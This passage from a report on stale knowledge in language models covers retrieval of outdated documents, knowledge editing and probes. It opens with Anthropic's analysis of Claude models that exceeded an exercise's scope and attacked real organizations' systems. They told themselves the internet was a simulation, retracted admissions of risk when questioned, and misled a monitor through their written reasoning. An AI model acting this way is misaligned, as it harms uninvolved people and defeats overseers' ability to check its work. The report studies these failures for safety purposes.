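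In another exercise, a more experimental Claude model that Anthropic has not named or released also questioned the date. The exercise software had shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, and the model went looking for the target on the real internet. Anthropic reports that the model deliberated for about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, over whether that internet was real. It considered whether the "real date" might not be June 2026 and whether the exercise ran in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". These words appear in an image whose text description attributes them to Mythos 5, but the caption, the surrounding section and the action number, 627, all fit the unnamed model.

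Mythos 5 started from the date and inferred a simulation. The research model introduced its conjecture with the word "unless", which suggests that it was using the date to explain away evidence that the internet was real. A replica with its clock set forward would explain any evidence from June 2026. The model concluded that it was in a replica, broke into an unrelated organization's systems, and stopped about 600 actions later when it recognized a real company's name.

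### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't pursue what its developers and users intend. It said the models had "arguably reasonably" believed what the prompt told them, but that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behavior regardless of what it believed.

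By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. It now attributed their behavior to biased reasoning, or selectively interpreting evidence to justify their actions, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

Researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real about 1 percent of the time. The research model, which had debated the question at length, had done so 31 percent of the time, and separate instances of it judged 66 percent of the outputs to come from real systems.

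These gaps may be partly reasonable. The separate instances did not see the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, and someone told this by a trusted source should need more evidence before concluding otherwise. The separate instances were also answering a direct question, while Mythos 5 often did not address the matter. But a trusted statement can't justify how Mythos 5 handled contrary evidence. For example, when security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

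Anthropic also went back to chosen points in the Mythos 5 run, edited the evidence and let the model continue. At the point just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which it said that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of continuations, whether Anthropic added signs of a real system, signs of a simulated one or neither, and in one continuation it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

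When the model read an explicit statement in a tool output that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, it never published the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish it. When reminded that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40 percent of the time if three of its own turns had followed.

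The research model's behavior depended more on what it believed. Anthropic reran it many times from the point where it had recognized that the company was real, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases, so the original stop may have been luck. It backed off every time when researchers began its written reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

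### How much the outdated date explains

The separate instances of Mythos 5 had the same weights as the one in the incident, and therefore the same outdated sense of the year, yet they recognized most of the evidence as real. The comparison is not a clean test, because some outputs probably contained no date, but a fixed belief in the weights can't by itself explain a gap between 79 percent and 1 percent.

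The model's answers also changed during the run while the year on the clock stayed the same. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged the possibility, usually with a hedge such as giving it a 10 percent chance. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online. It jumped back to about 40 percent after the software condensed the model's context a second time. The exact levels depend on how the question is worded, but the pattern came from something in the accumulated context, because an outdated belief about the year would not produce it.

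Four Claude models reached real systems in the same partner's exercises, and only two of them considered the date when questioning whether the internet was real.

| Model | How it mainly described the outside systems | Reported role of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Took 2026 as proof of staging |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | Suggested a future-dated replica |
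| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | None |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | None |

Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it. When researchers asked during the attack, it said 89 percent of the time that the company was real and 75 percent of the time that it had permission. Evidence that the business was long established changed little, but a note from the operator that access was prohibited ended the attack. An accurate sense of the date would not have helped, because the model was wrong about having permission.

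The false statement about internet access appeared in all four incidents and gave the models their first reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

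Training may have made the model more likely to reach this conclusion. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites and applications, so "this is only a simulation" was often true there. As with Gemini's disbelief in recent dates, a rule that held in training failed in real use. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts this way in only about 0.025 percent of episodes during reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, and that the share fell as training went on.

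The drive to finish the task probably explains more. The research model had lost its target and had no approved way to give up. When researchers changed its instructions so that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When they gave it unambiguous proof that the internet was real, it attacked no real system but always looked for another target that might be simulated. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working, and the model later broke into an outside system.

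Anthropic left some training tasks that taught models to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak signs that they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. A version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both versions came from the same partly trained model, so they presumably had much the same knowledge of dates. The difference in scores is further evidence that the bias depends on more than an old cutoff.

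At action 82, the model had just written that a real attack would be wrong, and it needed a reason to think this one was not real. The outdated date supplied one of the two reasons it gave. A correct sense of the date would have removed that reason, but the model would probably have found another, since its behavior changed little when researchers added much stronger evidence.

### A sincere stale belief or a convenient one

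A model that sincerely holds an outdated belief should drop it when shown good evidence, and its answer should stay the same regardless of who is asking or what the task requires. If the belief is merely convenient, the model should hold it more strongly whenever it helps with the task. Mythos 5's claim that its environment was simulated shows some signs of both.

Several facts suggest that the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation. It abandoned its original plan when the evidence was explicit, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. The model's early remark that a real attack would not be okay also suggests that it mattered to the model whether the target was real.

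Its answers to follow-up questions suggest the opposite. The share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent when the researchers framed the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent, although it had received no new evidence about the target.

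Publishing the package was reckless even if the model sincerely believed there was only a 5 percent chance that the target was real. If harming real systems is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise, the attack is worth the risk only when that chance is below 1 percent.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into ordinary language, but this has not settled the question. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool's output indicated in 44 cases that the environment was real. Such tools can produce descriptions that have no basis in the model, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

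Watching more runs doesn't separate the two explanations either. In 150 simulated repetitions of this kind of exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, which was correct in these tests. This could mean that believing it is in a simulation removes the model's restraint, or that the model's drive to finish the task leads it to adopt the belief as a justification.

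Both explanations may be partly right about the date. The model had nothing to gain from thinking that it was 2025, and Gemini models made similar mistakes when nobody had asked them to attack anything, so this belief was probably sincere. But Mythos 5 also treated the clock as proof of a simulation, when a later year than a model expects ordinarily means that time has passed since its training. It chose the explanation that allowed it to continue, and after it reached the internet it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

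A more direct test would replay action 82 with one added sentence giving the correct date and the model's cutoff. If the model then stopped, the outdated year would have been an important cause. None of the experiments Anthropic describes changed only the date. Outsiders may be able to run this test, because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. It has also given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation initially set to last eight weeks.

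A model's stated belief can mislead whoever checks its work, whether or not the belief is sincere. Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 that checks completed work for sabotage and unusually reckless behavior. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The monitor is a language model with a knowledge cutoff, so it too may treat a 2026 date as suspicious unless its operator supplies the current date.

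## Retrieved documents that are themselves out of date

Retrieval is the usual remedy for outdated knowledge in a model's weights. It can help only if the system searches, which ChatGPT did not do when Wired asked about Maduro, and if the model accepts the results, which Gemini often did not. The retrieved documents may also be out of date. An old document can leave an outdated answer uncorrected, or lead the model to give a wrong answer where it would have been right without the document.

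### From question to answer

Suppose a man who had a heart attack last year, and whose heart pumps normally, asks a chatbot whether to keep taking his beta-blocker. A system with retrieval typically goes through five steps:

1. The model writes a search query. If it adds "2024" because its training data ends around then, it steers the search toward old pages.
2. A search engine looks for matches in its index, a stored copy of the pages it covers. The index may include guidelines from several decades, and some copies may be older than the live pages.
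3. A ranking program, often called a re-ranker, sorts the matches and passes on the best few. A detailed article from 2017 may match the question better than a short notice about the 2025 trials.
4. The model reads the chosen passages and has to work out which of them still apply.
5. It writes an answer based on the passages and its own weights.

If only the 2017 article gets through the third step, nothing but the model's own knowledge can contradict it.

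### How much search helps

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the early measurements. On April 26, 2023, the researchers tested GPT-4, whose knowledge ended in 2021. It answered 28.6 percent of their questions correctly without search and 75.6 percent with Google results in its prompt. On questions whose answers usually change within a year, accuracy rose from 12.0 to 59.2 percent. The researchers marked an answer wrong if it contained any false or outdated detail.

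Each search result in the prompt included its source and date, and the newest came last, nearest to the question. Sorting the results by date made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy, which was 74.8 percent with sorted results and 72.4 percent with the same results in random order. The number of results mattered more, with accuracy rising from 61.4 percent with one result to 77.6 percent with fifteen.

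Newer models score higher even before search is added. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with and without search in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, and all of them did better overall with it. With search, GPT-5.4's score rose from 69.4 to 85.7 percent on a selection of Vu and colleagues' questions, and from 48.6 to 70.1 percent on the full set of 144, which included much harder questions.

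Models almost always need search to answer questions about facts that changed after their cutoff. In *Look It Up*, since updated with tests from August 2026, Kale (2025) asked four models 288 simple questions about such facts, such as who now heads a company. Every answer a model gave without searching was wrong. With search available, overall accuracy ranged from 61 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 71 percent for GPT-5.

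To find out why searches failed, two annotators examined 75 wrong answers per model. Depending on the model, 40 to 53 percent of the errors came from outdated, poor or insufficient sources, and most of the rest came from badly worded queries. In only 7 to 16 percent did the model misuse a good source. Accuracy rose to between 85 and 91 percent when Kale bypassed the built-in search tools and gave the models a summary of Google's top two results.

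Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the two best models in their test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models had usually found the necessary evidence, but conflicting pages then misled them. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the disagreement. One good page is enough to answer who heads a company, while Hu and colleagues' set included expert questions that the writers had revised until leading models failed. Their test was also stronger, because they gave the model only the right documents and checked whether it could then answer.

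### A correct answer overturned by one old document

Ahmed and colleagues studied the reading step on its own. They use "stale-document poisoning" for cases in which a genuine but outdated document makes a model give up a correct answer. Unlike in ordinary data poisoning, nobody has planted false information.

The researchers collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For each, they wrote a question, a current answer, a superseded answer, and a short document supporting each answer. They first asked 12 models the medical questions without giving them any document. Accuracy ranged from 61 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 90 percent for DeepSeek V3, compared with 88 to 100 percent on 33 older, settled reversals.

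They then added the outdated document. Write E for the set of questions that a model answers correctly without a document. Then

poisoning rate = (questions in E that the model gets wrong with the old document) / (all questions in E).

The rate excludes questions outside E, which the model would have missed even without retrieval, so it measures only the harm that retrieval adds. An answer that becomes too vague to classify counts as wrong.

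In the mildest version, the context included a line with the document's year and the old recommendation, but no instruction on how to use it. This line overturned 30 percent of the 53 medical answers that counted for Llama 3.1 8B and 37 percent of the 51 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

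Falsely labeling the old document "most current" could do some of the same damage. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen's rate from 37 to 61 percent but Llama's only from 30 to 34 percent. The label had no detectable effect when the instruction was present.

The next table gives poisoning rates in percent for all four fields. The four open models received both the "most current" label and the instruction to follow the document.

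| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 26 | 11 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 had answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly in every field, yet it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which instruction it received, but the wording of their standard test suggests it was the same one. GPT-5.5's software and policy figures come from only 18 and 15 questions. Larger size didn't reliably protect models either, since the largest Llama model lost more medical answers than the smallest.

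A model that follows a document when told to is obeying an instruction, so the high rates mainly show the risk an operator takes by giving that instruction. Operators often have good reason to give it, because a company's own documents are usually newer than the model's training data. The rates of 30 and 37 percent are a better guide to the models' own judgment. Outside medicine, the rates without the instruction or the label were 15 to 17 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 29 to 44 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

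The models used current documents well. Six open models also received the current medical documents and were told to follow them. Each answered 86 or 87 of the 87 questions correctly and fixed 97 to 100 percent of the answers it had gotten wrong without the documents. The same willingness to defer to documents that corrects a model's outdated belief also lets an outdated document replace a correct belief. Simply training models to resist documents would bring back Gemini's problem.

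Noticing that a document may be old was not enough to prevent the error. In a separate test, the researchers asked the two small models whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B called all 87 outdated ones superseded, but it also rejected 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B called 76 of the outdated ones uncertain. When the researchers told the models to follow the same documents, Llama still got 35 of 53 questions wrong, and Qwen got 36 of the 49 questions on which it had been uncertain wrong.

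These results are limited as evidence about deployed products in several ways. The researchers wrote the documents as one-line statements based on official sources, while a real web page offers more clues to its age. Each poisoning test supplied one old document and no newer ones. All the models in the table except GPT-5.5 date from 2024.

### The same document on two dates

A second experiment tested whether models can tell when a document stops applying. For 50 of the reversals, official sources gave a clear end date for the old recommendation. Four models saw each old document twice, once with a question date at which it was still valid and once with a later one. The question, the two possible answers and the instructions stayed the same. The measure was

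gap = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it has been superseded).

A gap of 1 means the model always switched to the new answer when it should have, and a gap of 0 means the date made no difference.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
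| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues mention the end of the *Chevron* rule as an example of a reversal, which can illustrate such a test. Suppose a document from 2019 states the rule, and the question is whether judges must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The right answer is yes in March 2023 and no in March 2025, because the Supreme Court overturned the rule in June 2024.

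When the model was given only dates, it had 2019 alongside either 2023 or 2025, and even the large models usually did not switch. When it was also told that the rule applied until June 2024, it only had to place March 2023 before that month and March 2025 after it. With that statement added, the two large models switched in 47 to 50 of the 50 cases.

In the poisoning test, a model would first have to answer the same item correctly without the document, saying that judges now interpret such laws themselves. Llama 3.1 could get this right only by guessing, because its training data ends in December 2023, before the ruling. A model that knows of the ruling would count as poisoned if the 2019 document made it answer that judges must defer.

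The poor results with dates only are partly excusable. Many documents from 2019 still apply in 2025, so the dates alone don't show that a court changed the rule in between. A model would have to know about the change already. When the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates.

The researchers' internal analysis of the two large models fits this explanation. When they copied the internal activity at the question date from a prompt where the document was valid into one where it was not, the models regained almost all of their preference for the old answer. Copying the activity at the document's own date had almost no effect. The parts of the model involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so large models seem to have the necessary skill but usually lack the end date. Most documents don't contain that date because their authors could not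 know it.

### When the search also finds the current document

A real search usually returns several pages, and the task is easier when one of them is current. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 test questions built from changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Given one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93 percent correctly and 4 percent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. With one outdated passage added, it answered 81 percent correctly and 15 percent wrongly. The prompt included the current date, the date of every passage, and an instruction to prefer the most up-to-date information.

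Putting the newest passage first can help one model and hurt another. When the context held one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90 percent of the time with the newer passage first and 75 percent with it last. Qwen2.5-7B was right 42 percent of the time with the newer passage first and 70 percent with it last.

Newer models seem to handle outdated documents better. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8 percent of their questions correctly from the right documents alone and 64.6 percent when they added outdated ones. Newer pages that answered a slightly different question lowered accuracy more, to 55.6 percent. In one example, pages from before February 2024 name two sound engineers who tied for the most Album of the Year awards, with four each. A page from 2026 names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most. A system that always uses the newest page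 would answer Swift, which is wrong if the question also covers engineers.

Dates can also be wrong, since websites sometimes republish old articles under a new date to attract readers. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. In their hardest test, which added republished and invented claims and hid the websites' names, GPT-5.4 mini scored 34.0 percent. Having a model first judge each document and discard the unsuitable ones raised the score to 43.1 percent.

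### Ranking by recency

Many systems try to remove old documents in the ranking step, before the model reads anything. Without this correction, the ranking often favors old documents. *FRESCO* (An, Lee et al., 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions about current facts, each with one right passage and 50 wrong ones. Among the wrong passages that ranked above the right one, 84 to 98 percent were outdated. That share depends on how many of the 50 were outdated, but the result makes sense because re-rankers mainly compare meaning, and a detailed old passage about a team's coach closely matches a question about the coach.

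A simple correction adds a bonus for newness. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* uses the formula below, which the 2025 paper combines with a default half-life of 14 days:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14).

A page from today with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.72. An eight-week-old page with a similarity of 0.90 scores only 0.65, so the newer page ranks higher even though it matches less well. This may be right for news. For medical guidelines the formula is nearly useless, because the recency bonus is practically zero for both a two-year-old document and a ten-year-old one. The half-life has to match how quickly the subject changes.

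Favoring new pages can also push current documents out of the top results. In Ouyang and colleagues' simulated search engine, an outdated document appeared among the top five results for 88 percent of questions. A recency bonus reduced this to 50 percent, but it lowered the share of questions with a current document in the top five from 87 to 70 percent.

An and colleagues found a similar drawback and a way to avoid most of it. Their score reaches 100 when the right passages always come first. One recency method raised the score on changing facts from 62 to 78 but lowered it on stable ones from 61 to 40. They then ran an automated search for better instructions for a language model that re-ranks the passages. One set of instructions matched the gain on changing facts and left the score on stable ones at 61, presumably because a language model can interpret the question and tell whether newness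 matters.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a formula that weights similarity and year equally and adds a small bonus for text stating that it replaces earlier guidance. Each question had one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, error rates fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. The largest drop was from 64 to 54 percent, for Qwen in law. These rates appear to cover all the questions, including those the models would have missed unaided, so they are not comparable with the earlier poisoning rates.

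Over half of the answers were still wrong, perhaps partly because the formula scales years between the oldest and newest document in the index. If the index spans 40 years, a document that is two years newer gains only 0.5 × 2/40 = 0.025 points. An older document whose similarity is 0.06 higher gains 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 points, so it still ranks higher.

The benefit also depended on correct dates. Without any dates, three of the four combinations of model and field improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse. None of these changes was statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the formula never selected the current document in any field, so a website that puts today's date on every page could make the ranking worse than a ranking based on similarity alone.

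### Recording when information stops applying

A database that stores an end date with each document could avoid much of this guesswork. Laws suit this approach, as the tests on German law showed, because legislatures publish the dates when rules take effect and end.

When a fact can have only one value at a time, a database can retire the old value automatically. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a database for AI agents that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "requests, newest version, 2.31.0". When someone enters 2.32.0 for the same subject and relation, a fixed rule retires the old value but keeps it in the history. When the system had to answer, ordinary retrieval returned the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time, and MemStrata almost never did. Yadav works for the company that makes MemStrata, so independent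 tests would be useful.

The rule acts only after someone has entered the new value, and an incorrect new entry would retire a correct old one. Medical guidance is also harder to store this way, because an old guideline, such as one on beta-blockers, can be outdated for one patient and valid for another.

### Retraining the model or editing its weights

Developers can also update a model's weights. Retraining a leading model from scratch is very expensive, so researchers have studied continued training, in which an existing model is trained further on newer text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 114 successive crawls of the web. With a fixed share of older text mixed in, the model predicted general web text about as well as one trained from scratch, using 2.6 times less computation. Without the older text, it forgot more of what it had learned about the general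 web.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) also reports little forgetting when a model trains on text from after its cutoff, and finds that the benefit depends mainly on the quality of the new data. This makes frequent updates more realistic. But a model that predicts new web text well may still give an old fact instead of the new one, and the older text in the training mix repeats many of the old claims.

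Knowledge editing is a more targeted method that changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, such as who governs Pennsylvania. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edits made one after another, as they would be in practice. After up to 1,000 edits, the best method produced the intended answer 40.5 percent of the time, and the others averaged 9.3 percent.

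*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that edits can also damage or erase a model's other knowledge. Even a successful edit may be shallow. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models can recite facts learned through training but often fail to combine them. A model might name Josh Shapiro as governor and still address a letter about state business to Tom Wolf. The same paper cites a finding that disabling fewer than 10 percent of the edited weights undid over 70 percent of the edits made with two well-known methods.

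Model editing has trouble with facts that keep changing. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made a series of edits to record who was the world's richest person on different dates. The later edits overwrote the earlier ones, leaving the model with a single dominant answer for every date. A database can keep all the names with their dates, and its operator can correct an entry without changing the model.

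## Whether a model can detect that its own knowledge is outdated

A model that could tell which of its beliefs were out of date could search only when necessary. For example, it could look up a state's current governor but answer questions about the French Revolution from memory. To do this, it would need some sign, in its answers or its internal activity, that distinguishes facts that have changed from those that have not.

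### Asking a model for its cutoff

In 2026 a user asked GPT-5.5 for its training cutoff and described the result in *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The model answered June 2024 in one product and August 2025 in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives the cutoff as December 1, 2025. The user suspected that OpenAI was secretly running an older model. Others replied that models are bad at describing themselves, or that this one might be repeating a date from a system prompt. A reply signed "Mark G.", which mentioned "our internal team", acknowledged the mismatch but did not explain it.

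A model's mistaken belief about its cutoff may also affect its other answers. When another user asked GPT-5.5, without web search, for the latest news on the war in Ukraine, its account stopped in June 2024. If the documented cutoff is right, the model had probably learned about later events but left them out.

When asked for their knowledge cutoff, models usually give a date that is too early. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the dates given by their makers and with measured cutoffs. It measured the cutoffs by asking each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for dates after which its answers suddenly got worse. Some models had two such drops.

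| Model | Model's own answer | Maker's date | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | January 2025 | March and June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 3 | October 2023 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
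| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Of the 23 models whose makers had published cutoff dates, 17 gave an earlier date than the maker, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. One cause may be older chatbots' answers in the training data. For example, gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, which was GPT-3.5's cutoff, and the web probably contains many GPT-3.5 answers giving that date. Fine-tuning examples may matter too, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that these examples largely determine which year a model gives as the current one.

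Placing the cutoff too early doesn't always make models cautious, so it isn't always a safe mistake. After the last measured drop, GPT-4o declined 99 percent of the questions, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32 percent, even though its stated cutoff was 2021.

A model that correctly gives the knowledge cutoff stated by its maker may still not take it into account when answering a particular question. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers required action. The European Union had made this value its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model's answer relied on older, less protective US thresholds and included no warning that they might be outdated.

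### Whether confidence falls on changeable facts

A model might still express doubt about individual facts. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In one prompt, the model chose a value from a list. In another, it chose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value".

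GPT-5 reported knowing only 38 percent of the facts. Yet it chose the right value for 76 percent of a harder subset, which excluded numbers that barely differed from the previous month's. When it reported not knowing a fact, it still chose the right value 61 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent for guessing.

Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know values until early 2023, seven quarters later. Such overclaiming is the mistake that matters more for outdated knowledge. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. A model can therefore recognize where its knowledge ends, at least when the question names a date. However, the inflation rate first published for June 2023 never changes, so the test doesn't show whether a model doubts an answer that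 was right during training but has since changed.

Research on stated confidence can miss outdated knowledge. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, excludes claims whose truth changes over time. It also warns that a stated confidence level may be a learned way of speaking that doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty.

An earlier paper, *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024), measured confidence by the probability that a model gives to the first piece of its answer. It compared changeable facts, such as a footballer's current team, with fixed ones, such as a place of birth. Llama 2's average confidence was 0.55 on fixed facts with a single answer and 0.28 on changeable facts. The version fine-tuned for chat was much more confident on both, and almost as confident on changeable facts (0.79) as on fixed ones (0.88). Yet its accuracy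 score was only 32 out of 100 on changeable facts, compared with 56 on fixed ones.

Models do better when someone asks them directly whether an answer is likely to change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 12 models, using real users' questions in seven languages. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, while random guessing would score 0.637. But the models' uncertainty about their answers was only weakly correlated with whether those answers could change (0.17 to 0.35). A model may recognize that an answer can change and still confidently give an old one.

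Changeability also predicted when GPT-4o would search the web. The correlation was 0.66 or higher for the two measures of changeability, and at most 0.36 for any measure of uncertainty. But a changeable fact hasn't necessarily changed. For example, who governs a state can change, but on most days it stays the same.

### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues looked inside models for a sign that a fact had in fact changed. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one property from them:

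score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

where h₁ to h_d are the activations, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit labeled examples. Here a positive score means "changed" and a negative one "unchanged". The examples came from their 3,511 questions about who holds a post or owns a company. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of six models on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. They took the activations from the first meaningful piece of the model's answer.

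The measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Each question names a year, which could give the answer away. If the year is long before the cutoff, the answer can't have changed since training, so a probe could score well just by detecting the year. To limit this, the researchers repeated the test using only questions about years after each model's cutoff.

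| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 |

The restriction lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. It probably doesn't remove the clue entirely, because a question about 2026 is still more likely than one about 2023 to have an answer that changed after Llama 2's cutoff.

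Methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged only 0.49 to 0.57 on the same test. These methods included word probabilities, the variation among repeated answers, and probes trained to recognize correct statements. Comparing repeated answers doesn't help because a model with an outdated belief gives the same answer each time.

Uncertainty is still somewhat informative. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible words. It averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for names already outdated at the cutoff, and 2.93 for confabulations. But a filter for high entropy missed 55 percent of those outdated names, and 31 percent of them were given with more confidence than the typical correct answer. Models also get many unchanged facts wrong and may be uncertain about those too, which probably explains much of the near-chance result.

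Elbadry and colleagues make the stronger claim that methods based on correctness or uncertainty can't detect change at all. They treat each probe's weights as a direction in activation space. The direction for change was nearly at right angles to those for correctness and uncertainty, and removing those two directions altered the change probe's AUROC by at most 0.001. The poor results of the other methods are more convincing than the right angles, which are weak evidence alone because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other.

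### Identical questions, different cutoffs

To check whether the probe was only detecting that a model had named a past holder, the researchers looked at answers that did so even though the fact had not changed since the model's cutoff. Llama 2, for example, named Toshiba as the owner of Dynabook. In all six models, these answers had negative average scores, while outdated answers about changed facts had positive ones.

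The researchers also asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. For example, Pennsylvania got a new governor after Llama 2's cutoff and before Mistral's. If the probes work as intended, Llama 2's should indicate a change and Mistral's should not. Across 12 pairs, the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score was between 0.975 and 0.998. In the pairs for which the researchers give the figure, the newer model's probe alone indicated a change in at most 0.2 percent of cases.

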